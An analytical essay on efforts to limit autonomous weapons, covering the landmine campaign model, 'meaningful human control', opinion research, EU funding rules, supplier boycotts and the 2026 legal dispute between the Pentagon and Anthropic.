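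Six organisations started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Armies regarded the mine as an ordinary defensive weapon, but the campaigners described it as a device that maims farmers and children long after a war ends. They demanded a total ban, which was easy to understand and left officials little room to claim they already complied. Doctors and researchers documented the harm with hospital records, casualty counts and photographs. The press took up the story, Princess Diana visited partly cleared minefields, and governments that wanted to keep their mines had to explain why. By 1996 the campaign had 600 member groups in more than 40 countries, according to *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (Horowitz and Macdonald, 2017). The treaty banning landmines followed a year later.

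Each step makes the next one possible. Journalists have little to report without documented harm, and a minister faces no consequences for refusing if there is no publicity. The method is weakest at the last step, because a government can often relieve the embarrassment by changing its public statements without changing its military's orders.

### How "meaningful human control" spread

Article 36, a small British group named after the treaty rule on weapons reviews, proposed the standard for autonomous weapons in April 2013, when it called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Most critics at the time wanted to ban a type of weapon that had no agreed definition. Article 36 focused on what people must do, so diplomats did not have to decide whether a particular machine was a "killer robot". Several delegations were using the group's phrase by the first informal CCW meeting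 in May 2014. In 2015 Elon Musk and thousands of others signed an open letter urging a ban on weapons that lack meaningful human control.

In 2016 the campaign group Article 36 set out what "meaningful human control" required. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and its users should have accurate information about the weapon and the place where they use it. Someone should be able to intervene in time, and someone should be accountable. In 2026 some delegations wanted much the same requirements in the CCW experts' report but failed to get them included.

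The phrase "meaningful human control" probably spread because it was vague. Few governments want to argue against meaningful control, and one that accepts the phrase can decide later what it means. Horowitz and Macdonald objected that the phrase only moves the dispute from how to define an autonomous weapon to how to define "meaningful".

Governments that disliked the phrase "meaningful human control" mostly used their own wording instead. The United States kept its older standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and NATO and Britain adopted similar phrases. "Meaningful" implies a minimum that outsiders might check, while "appropriate" lets whoever uses the weapon decide how much is enough. Still, these governments conceded that people must play some part, which makes it harder for them to defend a weapon that gives people no role.

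The campaign's language often appears in declared policy, such as the British policy paper, but is much harder to find in the internal rules of major military powers.

### The coalition and its test of success

Ten organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2012. Some of its leaders, such as Jody Williams and Mary Wareham, had worked on the landmine campaign. In November 2012, a Human Rights Watch report clarified the idea of a "killer robot". Until then, according to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, people had confused the subject with the debate over drones. The campaign launched in London in April 2013 with a friendly-looking robot that handed out bumper stickers near Parliament. It had 64 member groups in 28 countries by 2017 and 160 in 66 countries by 2020.

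*Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) examines why campaigners took up the issue of autonomous weapons. The cause had no identifiable victims, simple message or government sponsor, and some humanitarian experts thought robots might reduce civilian deaths. Campaigns on nuclear weapons and on explosives in populated areas were already competing for money and staff. The paper attributes the choice to a small circle of professionals who move between the main disarmament groups and look for issues that suit their skills and contacts. It also finds that organisations compete to be first on a new subject.

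Campaigners can choose a cause for reasons of both career and conscience, so this explanation has no bearing on whether the cause is good. It does help explain why the coalition first asked for a treaty banning a category of weapon, as its predecessors had, even though autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon.

The Stop Killer Robots coalition set out its current aims in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, published in August 2026. It would accept "nothing less" than negotiations on a binding instrument, which it thought could be finished in one year. It cared more about starting the negotiations than about which forum held them, and it wanted them to produce a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It also worried that diplomats were neglecting human control because they were so focused on legal compliance. By its count, 130 countries supported binding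 rules. The CCW conference in November did not meet the coalition's demand for negotiations, and the coalition criticised the new mandate as diluted, according to JURIST.

None of these aims concerns what a military orders or does. That is reasonable for a campaign whose next target is a conference, but the coalition could achieve every aim without any major military changing a rule. Some campaigners judge their work by more than its effect on governments. In *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, Hine-Wai Loose of the group Control Arms says that people caught up in the worst situations need to know "someone is out there trying to stop whatever is happening".

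### What the earlier campaigns had

The table compares the campaign with its two main models.

| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Victims** | Many injured civilians, with photographs and hospital data | Many civilian casualties | Few confirmed cases, and those hard to prove |
| **Definition** | States agreed on a ban first and a definition later | Broad ban, then arguments over exceptions | Working description in 2026, still disputed |
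| **Military value** | Major armies had substitutes for most purposes | Some armies still valued them | High where jamming cuts radio links |
| **Leading state** | Canada | Norway | Seven states sharing the role |
| **Time in the CCW** | Left after one failed review conference | Left after one failed review conference | Still there after three review conferences |

The lack of victims has received more attention than the other obstacles. The ban on blinding lasers shows that campaigners can win without many casualties to point to, but blindness is an injury everyone can imagine. A person killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as a person killed by a piloted one, so a photograph of the victim doesn't show the lack of human control that the campaign opposes.

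Recent wars have partly removed this obstacle. Stop Killer Robots points to autonomous weapons on the battlefield in Ukraine, and their presence there makes the subject harder to dismiss as science fiction. The coalition also cites reports linking military AI to civilian harm in American operations in Iran and Israeli operations in Gaza. But those reports largely concern software that proposes targets for people to approve, so a ban on autonomous weapons might not have protected the victims.

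The same wars have also made the military value of autonomous weapons a bigger obstacle to a ban. Horowitz and Macdonald thought this value was potentially the most important difference from landmines, which newer technology had largely replaced by the 1990s. In 2017 they could say only that autonomy might prove useful when communications failed, but armies have since seen this in practice in Ukraine. The war there gives defence ministries their best reason to refuse a ban, though it also helps campaigners show that the problem is real.

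War has done less to change the dispute over definitions, which diplomats narrowed somewhat in September 2026. It hasn't produced a single leading state either, and seven governments jointly led the push for a protocol at the November conference. In October, a cross-regional group of seven had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A group can divide the work of drafting and persuading. But Canada and Norway also invited willing states to finish a treaty without the major powers, and a group may find it harder to decide which member should take that risk.

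The earlier campaigns left the CCW more quickly. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* attributes part of the delay over autonomous weapons to the pandemic, which forced diplomats into online and hybrid meetings. That may explain a year or two, but the stronger reason is probably that the earlier campaigners could offer states a ban on a recognisable object.

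### What polls and experiments have found

Campaigners have a legal as well as a political reason to care about public opinion. The Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, refers to the "dictates of public conscience", and some lawyers argue that a weapon most people find abhorrent could violate it.

Early polls helped the campaign. In a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, about 55% of American adults opposed autonomous weapons. Carpenter (2013) reported in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* that military personnel, veterans and people with family in the military were more opposed than the general public, and that active-duty troops were the most opposed. In later polls by Ipsos for Human Rights Watch, about 61% of respondents across many countries were opposed. In the 2020 round, 66% of opponents said that letting machines decide to kill would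 cross a moral line, and 42% worried about technical failures.

These polls mostly asked about the weapons without context. In 2016 Michael Horowitz, who later ran the Pentagon office that revised the autonomous weapons directive, asked a version of Carpenter's question and gave some respondents more context. Opposition weakened when people heard that the weapons would be more useful than the alternatives, for example by protecting American troops.

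Carpenter disputed Horowitz's conclusions in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), noting that even the undecided people in her own survey leaned towards caution. Horowitz defended his study in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), but called her survey "path-breaking". Both kinds of question are useful, because an unprompted answer may be better evidence of conscience, while a government that wants to buy the weapons will give voters the kind of reasons Horowitz gave his respondents.

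Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested which reasons affect public opinion on autonomous weapons. In June 2022 they gave 999 Americans a story about a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. A commander plans to attack a suspected training camp in a village and can use either a remotely piloted drone or one that chooses its own targets. The researchers varied what they told people about the risk that each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents, then asked which drone the commander should use.

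| What respondents heard | Odds of choosing the autonomous drone, compared with the row above | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing about relative risk** | – | 7% |
| **Both drones carry the same risk** | 2.0 times as high | About 13% |
| **The piloted drone is somewhat riskier** | 10.2 times as high | About 61% |
| **The piloted drone is much riskier** | 1.2 times as high, not a significant difference | About 66% |

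The odds are the share of people who choose the autonomous drone divided by the share who don't, so 7% means odds of 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075. The last three percentages are estimates from multiplying those odds by each ratio in turn.

People evidently assume that machines make more mistakes. A separate sample of 300 Americans guessed, on average, that the autonomous drone had a 55% risk of hitting the wrong target, against 37% for the piloted one. But this doesn't fully explain the preference for the piloted drone, because most people still chose it when told that the risks were equal.

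Other arguments had less effect. A fifth group heard that the risks were equal and that officers would answer for unlawful deaths, but the information about officers made no significant difference. People who cared more about human dignity chose the autonomous drone less often, but many of them put that concern aside when the piloted drone was even modestly riskier. In a separate survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by an autonomous drone and being killed by a piloted one.

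The experiment probably overstates how easily real opinion would change. Respondents had to choose a drone for a strike that was going ahead anyway, so someone who picked the autonomous one might still support a treaty against such weapons. They also received the error rates as facts, whereas in a real debate the manufacturer and its critics would publish different figures.

Even so, the result is awkward for campaigners who argue that machines can't tell soldiers from civilians, because that argument weakens if the machines improve. Rosendorf and colleagues recommend combining it with the argument that automated killing is wrong in itself. The moral argument would still apply if the technology improved, but it persuaded fewer people in their experiment.

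The newest large poll is less encouraging for the campaign than the early ones. In January 2026 Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports that respondents in every country gave the lowest rating to a system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. But its average score fell below the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

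This doesn't prove that people have come to accept autonomous weapons since the earlier Ipsos polls, because the wording changed. The new question was about whether using a "defense system" was appropriate, not whether respondents opposed it, and a "defense system" sounds more acceptable than a weapon that targets people. The survey also left out countries at war, such as Ukraine and Russia.

Belief that AI benefits society was the best predictor of support. For the fully autonomous system, it predicted people's answers about four times as strongly as a moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions did. Across all six uses together, the moral objection barely predicted support. Opinion on these weapons may therefore depend partly on people's experience with chatbots and other civilian products, which disarmament campaigners have little influence over.

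Some weapons carry a stigma that better performance doesn't remove. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, asked 1,046 Americans in January 2023 to judge military strikes that varied in the weapon, the expected civilian deaths and the chance of success. Civilian deaths mattered most, but people often preferred a strike with a more accepted weapon even when the alternative would work better or kill fewer people. Cyber attacks were the most popular, followed by conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons.

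The study did not include autonomous weapons. If campaigners could attach a similar stigma to them, greater accuracy would do less to make them acceptable. The Nigerian drone experiment suggests that campaigners had not done this in the United States by 2022, since a modest difference in risk was enough to persuade a majority.

### When governments campaign against a treaty

Governments can also try to change opinion, and they have an advantage on security questions because they can claim to know more. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, tested this on 1,219 Americans. The United States government has tried to discredit the 2017 treaty, which bans the possession of nuclear weapons. Respondents saw either official criticism of the treaty or information about what other social groups thought of it.

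Both kinds of message could turn people against the nuclear ban treaty. Official criticism worked best, especially when it raised specific security or institutional problems with the treaty. But the messages had little effect on people's existing opposition to nuclear weapons. A government can therefore turn voters against a ban without winning their support for the weapon itself.

Officials could try the same with autonomous weapons, for instance by arguing that Russia and China would ignore a treaty. Most people know less about these weapons than about nuclear ones, so their views may be even easier to change. This would need testing, though, because people may also trust officials less on a subject that involves AI companies.

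### What shaming achieves

Campaigners also try to shame governments directly, and most research on whether this works concerns human rights. In her 2008 article *Sticks and Stones*, Emilie Hafner-Burton studied 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. After public criticism from the UN, campaign groups or the press, governments often improved political rights, but many continued or increased killings and torture. She suggests that some governments couldn't control the people committing the abuses, while others used violence to offset the reforms they had made.

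Matthew Krain reached a more hopeful result in *J'accuse!* (2012). He examined genocides and mass political killings between 1976 and 2008 and found that the killing became less severe when Amnesty International, the Northern media or the UN's human rights commission criticised those responsible. The two studies measure different things, so both may be right. The effect of criticism is also hard to isolate, because critics tend to speak up when abuses are at their worst, and those abuses might have declined anyway.

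Hafner-Burton's finding is the more useful warning about military rules. A defence ministry under pressure may make the easiest concession, such as adopting a new principle on human control, and continue to buy the weapons it wanted.

The effect of criticism also depends on who makes it. In *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, Rochelle Terman argues that criticism from a friendly government can be effective because the target values the relationship. Criticism from a rival looks like an attack on the country, and the country's leaders may win support at home by defying the rival. Friendly governments are also more reluctant to criticise, because they value the relationship too.

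On this argument, American complaints about Russian autonomous drones would probably achieve little and might make the drones a matter of national pride. Belgium, a NATO ally that supports a binding protocol, is better placed to criticise American weapons but has more to lose. Campaign groups have no alliance to protect, but Moscow can easily present a group based in New York or London as a tool of its rivals.

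Praise may be more useful than shame when a norm is new. Petrova (2019) argues in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* that the landmine and cluster munition bans first spread because governments wanted to lead and campaigners praised them for it. Opposition from the major powers even helped these norms take off. The campaign on autonomous weapons offers a similar reward by publishing lists of supporters. According to Løvold, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject in October 2026, seven more than voted for the previous year's resolution. But praise mainly attracts governments that want to be seen as humanitarian leaders, and few of those build autonomous weapons.

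### From public opinion to military rules

Researchers have measured several of the steps by which a public campaign could lead to a military order, though mostly on other subjects. For autonomous weapons, they have shown that information about accuracy and usefulness can change what Americans say they prefer, but not how long the change lasts or whether it affects how anyone votes.

Some evidence also suggests that public opinion affects people in power. Allison and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Chu and Recchia in which polling data changed senior politicians' views on international questions. They also cite Lin-Greenberg's 2021 finding that public resistance makes military officers wary of recommending force, and a 2025 study by Smetana and others in which public preferences affected policymakers' willingness to support nuclear use.

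All three concern positions on foreign policy or decisions to use force. A military strike may be on the news within hours, and an officer who recommends it can expect the public to react. A directive on autonomy attracts much less attention, and few voters would notice if an official removed a sentence about human judgment. The claim that public opposition makes militaries write stricter rules on autonomous weapons is therefore still an assumption. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that their survey does not show how attitudes become policy.

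Researchers could test whether public opinion affects these rules by showing polls on autonomous weapons to some defence officials but not others, then asking all of them to choose between draft rules. They would also need to know what the officials and their officers wanted beforehand. Carpenter's survey found that opposition to autonomous weapons was strongest among active-duty troops, so a military that keeps people in control may be following the wishes of its own members, regardless of public opinion.

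## Withholding money, weapons and technology

If someone refuses to pay for a weapon, sell a part or share research, a defence ministry has to find another source, change its plans or accept a condition, whereas it can answer criticism with a statement. Funders, scientists and software companies have all tried such refusals over autonomous weapons, mostly since 2018.

### What gives a refusal force

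Whether a refusal changes a military's rules depends mainly on how much the military needs what is withheld, how easily it can replace the supplier, and whether it can punish the refusal. Suppose an army buys its drone cameras from one company, which announces that it will supply them only for drones that leave the choice of target to a person. If other companies make similar cameras, the army switches and its rules stay the same. If no other company makes them, the army may accept the condition for now while it pays someone to develop a substitute. If the government also buys the company's civilian products, it can threaten to cancel those orders.

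A military may find it easier to replace a supplier after a year, so one supplier's refusal often causes only a delay. Suppliers could maintain the pressure for longer by refusing together, but each would gain by giving in and taking the contract while the others refused.

Selling with conditions is harder than refusing to sell, because someone has to check that the buyer meets them. A refusal keeps the company out of a weapon it objects to, but it fails as pressure if the military builds the same weapon with another supplier's parts.

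### The European Defence Fund

In 2021 the European Union wrote the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" into law. The European Defence Fund has a budget of about €9.5 billion for 2021 to 2027 for research and development of military equipment. Article 10 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021), which governs the fund, bars funding for the development of lethal autonomous weapons that leave no "possibility for meaningful human control" over which people they select and attack. The fund may still pay for early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

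The European Parliament added the exclusion. Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, explains that the Commission's draft mentioned autonomous weapons only in its preamble, which left the matter to developments in international law. Parliament's first amendment covered all lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets. The final text is narrower because it applies only to strikes against people and requires only that such control be possible.

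Read literally, the regulation would let the fund pay for a new version of the Harpy because the Harpy attacks radars, even though a radar may well have a crew beside it. A drone that hunts infantry might also qualify if it had a mode in which an operator approves each target, even if armies used it in another mode.

All 27 member governments voted for the regulation. Turek, a lawyer at the Parliament who wrote the paper in a personal capacity for the campaign group Article 36, points out that some of them had opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks. This is awkward for them, as she says, but the vote doesn't show that they would accept the phrase in a treaty. For a government, a condition on a shared budget is a much smaller concession than a limit on its own army.

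A consortium applying for funding first fills in an ethics self-assessment, stating which functions of a weapon will be automated or autonomous and whether AI could make the weapon indiscriminate. If the software supports human decisions, the consortium must explain how people will keep meaningful control over the most important ones. The Commission then screens the proposal with the help of independent experts, and assesses it more fully if it raises serious ethical issues. The Commission must reject proposals it finds ethically unacceptable, and it writes conditions for the sensitive ones into the funding agreement.

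No international text on autonomous weapons provides for this much checking, and it happens while engineers can still change the design. The check is weakened because the experts rely on the applicants' own description, and it is unclear how strictly they apply the test. Turek recommended asking the fund's officials to explain the process in international discussions. The best evidence that the exclusion changes designs would be a published case in which the Commission turned down a drone or made a company add a way for a person to intervene.

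The exclusion puts little pressure on armed forces. The fund spends an average of about €1.35 billion a year, well under one percent of what EU governments spend on defence, so a government that wants an excluded weapon can pay for it itself. The regulation does not cover national programmes or arms exports. No penalties were needed, because the governments it restricts had agreed to it and may have had no such weapon planned. The exclusion matters more to companies. A project normally needs at least three organisations from three countries, and those that want EU money for a family of drones have to consider human control before they start.

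The exclusion has lasted so far. When the EU amended the regulation in December 2025 to let Ukraine take part in the fund, it kept the wording on autonomous weapons, although Ukraine was fighting with such weapons. But the regulation covers only this fund, which ends in 2027, so every other programme needs its own clause. The European Defence Industry Programme, which the EU adopted in late 2025 to support production and joint purchases, appears to have a similar exclusion. It is less clear whether there is one in SAFE, a scheme from May 2025 that offers governments up to €150 billion in loans to buy weapons, about sixteen times the fund's whole budget.

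### Export licences and terms of use

Governments that license arms exports can attach conditions, and many make the buyer promise not to resell a weapon without permission. A licence could also require a person to approve each attack. The exporter could ship a drone with autonomous targeting locked, and could stop software updates if the buyer unlocked it.

No government has announced a licence with a condition of this kind, though one may exist, since licences are usually confidential. The nearest public example is an American policy of February 2015, under which buyers of armed drones had to agree to principles for their proper use, including respect for the laws of war. The principles didn't cover what part a person had to play in an attack.

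The drone trade also shows why exporters hesitate to restrict sales. When the United States refused or delayed sales of armed drones to Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, all three bought Chinese ones. Washington loosened its export rules in 2018 and again in 2020, partly to win customers back. If it required human control as a condition of sale, buyers could again go elsewhere unless China, Turkey and Israel adopted the same condition. The condition might work better on a component with few makers, such as an advanced chip, but a chip's maker has little idea which weapon the chip will end up in.

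A private supplier can put conditions in its terms of use, and sometimes it can enforce them directly. In February 2023 SpaceX said it had taken steps to stop Ukraine's military from using its Starlink satellite service to control drones, because it had never meant the service for weapons. Ukraine had little power to resist, since it badly needed Starlink, had no real substitute and could hardly punish the company. But the restriction was not about keeping people in control of weapons, and it may even have weakened that control, because a drone that loses its link to an operator is more useful if it can find its own target.

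### Conditions on military aid

Research on conditional military aid suggests when conditions on autonomous weapons might work, although it covers conditions on human rights, reform and foreign policy. Sullivan, Tessman and Li found in *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation* (2011) that governments receiving more American military aid mostly cooperated less with the United States. One explanation is that Washington gives the most aid to governments whose support it needs, and those governments know they are needed. But the United States may also give more aid to governments that were already uncooperative, in which case the aid did not cause the poor cooperation.

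In *The Forgotten Front* (2017), Walter Ladwig compared American aid to the Philippines, South Vietnam and El Salvador and found that the United States had more influence when it made aid conditional than when it gave aid first and hoped for gratitude. In December 1983, for example, Vice President George H. W. Bush told El Salvador's leaders that American support depended on action against the death squads. The government moved several officers out of their posts, and death squad killings fell.

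El Salvador's army needed the aid to survive a civil war, had no other patron, and couldn't retaliate. American diplomats could also check its compliance by counting bodies. A donor that asked for human control over drones would have no comparable way to verify it.

Donors also have to be willing to stop the aid. In February 2024 the Biden administration began requiring written assurances that recipients would use American weapons lawfully. Three months later it reported that Israel had probably used some of them in ways that broke humanitarian law, but it judged Israel's assurances credible and kept sending most of the weapons. The Trump administration dropped the requirement in February 2025. Washington would probably not enforce a promise about human control either, if doing so meant cutting off an ally it wanted to keep supplying.

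### Investors and the boycott of KAIST

Investors have the least influence of these groups. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has long excluded makers of cluster munitions and landmines. In 2020 a government-appointed committee proposed adding lethal autonomous weapons, but the government did not name them in the guidelines it issued the next year. An exclusion would have little direct effect, because a company with government orders can usually find other shareholders. It is also hard to decide which companies to exclude, because a software update may be enough to make an ordinary drone autonomous.

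Scientists had quicker success in South Korea. In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a leading public university, opened a centre for military AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. In April more than fifty AI researchers from about thirty countries announced a boycott in a letter organised by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work on its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control.

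KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, gave that promise almost at once and said the university had never intended to build such weapons. The researchers called off the boycott within a week. All three conditions favoured the scientists, because a university that competes for international standing needs foreign colleagues, can't replace a whole field of them, and can't punish them.

But KAIST's pledge changed little for the South Korean military. The centre stayed open and kept working on command systems, undersea navigation and object recognition. If the president was right about the university's intentions, KAIST gave up nothing. Hanwha and the defence ministry also remained free to do the same research elsewhere. The pledge is therefore almost no evidence that scientists can influence an army, though it is good evidence that they can influence a university.

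### Google and Project Maven

Google's employees pressed their company to withhold its technology from the military. The Pentagon had started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage with AI, and in March 2018 the press reported that Google was helping. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract. A week later it published AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies made mainly to injure people, but allowed other military work.

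The employees had leverage because Google needed them. In 2018 experienced AI engineers were scarce and Google's rivals were eager to hire them, while the contract was small by Google's standards. Google had far less leverage over the Pentagon, which found other contractors. Palantir, a data-analysis company, later built the Maven Smart System, which the American military now uses widely. The programme lost some time, but no military rule is known to have changed as a result.

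Maven was also an odd target for anyone concerned mainly with human control, because it labelled objects in video for analysts to look at and did not fire weapons. The employees objected to taking part in war at all, so no wording about human judgment would have satisfied them.

Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, said that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values to support national security. By then the company faced more competition for government contracts, and its staff had less power over it. In April 2024 it had fired about fifty employees after protests over a contract with the Israeli government. Because Google had written the pledge alone, it didn't need anyone else's agreement to drop it.

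### Anthropic's terms and the Pentagon's demand

The 2026 conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the strongest test so far of what one supplier can do. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than its other customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". It set these limits only in writing, and it couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it. In July 2025, with both limits in force, the Pentagon signed an agreement worth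 up to $200 million with the company.

Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons was stricter than the Pentagon's directive, which lets senior officials approve a weapon that picks its targets. But the ban did not cover decision-support systems such as the Maven Smart System, where Claude helped sort and analyse intelligence.

In the autumn of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new department-wide platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Rosen notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that Hegseth's memorandum gave officials 180 days to do this.

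Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave mainly technical reasons in his emails to the Pentagon. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that a mistake could be grave. He said his proposals were based on knowledge of how the models behave and were not meant to second-guess how the department runs operations. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But the company also had a moral reason, telling the court that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

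The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what it may do and that a supplier should not add further limits. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the dispute was over who sets the limits, and perhaps over what other suppliers would ask for if Anthropic got its way.

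Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, raised a more practical objection. He testified that Anthropic's leaders said in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. A commander has good reason not to depend on a tool if using it might require calling its maker during an attack. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

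### The designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Claude is both dangerous and essential.

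Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic, although his department would keep using Claude for up to six months. The formal designation followed in early March, while American forces were using Claude in the war with Iran. On 4 March, the day the letter reached Anthropic, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

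The designation could do far more damage than a cancelled contract. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, records Anthropic's evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Duffy reports in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that a senior defence official had already told Axios the department would make the company "pay a price for forcing our hand". Whatever the legal merits, other suppliers could see that they might face similar losses if they refused.

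The Pentagon took longer to replace Claude than the 180 days it had allowed, which ended at the start of September. On 3 September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban despite comments by the commerce secretary (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). A week later the department expected to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

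By 5 October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, relays a BBC report that the Pentagon was about two months late because so many systems contained the model, and that it had meanwhile expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) puts the delay at more than a month, which fits the official deadline better. Anthropic was hard to replace for about seven months, which inconvenienced the Pentagon but did not make it concede. Google, which had left Maven in 2018 on principle, was now among the companies the Pentagon could use instead.

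### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. It accepted use for all lawful purposes and said it had also secured the protections Anthropic wanted. The table compares the positions. The OpenAI row is based on the company's statements and press reports because the full contract is not public.

| | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Means of enforcement |
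|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's terms** | No lethal autonomous warfare | No mass surveillance | The contract alone |
| **Pentagon's demand** | Any lawful use | Any lawful use | None for the supplier |
| **OpenAI's agreement** | No directing of fully autonomous weapons | No mass domestic surveillance | Cloud-only use, OpenAI engineers with security clearance, a right to end the contract |

OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons looks easier to enforce than Anthropic's, but weaker. If the model runs only in the cloud, nobody can load it onto a drone that has to work without a connection, and engineers inside the Pentagon may notice a forbidden use. But in an excerpt that OpenAI published, the ban on independently directing autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, and its directive doesn't require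 a person to approve each attack, so on this wording the contract may add little to the rules the Pentagon already had.

Amodei told his staff that the agreement's safeguards were "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just taken his customer, but the excerpt partly supports him. Duffy says that OpenAI's only real remedy for a breach is to end the contract. Anthropic had assumed it could end its contract too. OpenAI may find that right hard to use now that the Pentagon has shown how it treats a supplier that refuses.

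### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. A federal court in California ruled for the company in August, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against it a month later.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| **Date** | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| **Law behind the designation** | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
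| **Who has to pose the risk** | An "adversary" | Any person |
| **Main finding** | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon had enough reason to see a security risk |
| **Result** | For Anthropic on most claims | The exclusion stands |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found the evidence against Anthropic weak. A four-page memorandum by Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. But Anthropic can't access a model once the military has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left the Pentagon's distrust of the company, based largely on Anthropic's statements to the press. Lin also pointed out that while the government treated Anthropic as a potential saboteur, it had kept discussing other projects with the company, including work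 on Mythos, Anthropic's newest model.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that two of three judges in Washington held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude in its systems as a risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas stressed at the hearing in May that the model was "still unpredictable". Anthropic had cited much the same unpredictability to explain why Claude should not run weapons, but the majority took it as a reason to let the Pentagon avoid the product.

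The rulings don't directly contradict each other, because they concern different laws. Together they leave Anthropic excluded from defence contracts but able to work with the rest of the government. The split was much the same in April, when the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation and MeriTalk reported that contractors still could not use Claude on defence work.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, a technology industry association, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct can now count as a supply-chain risk, which leaves contractors less certain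 of their position.

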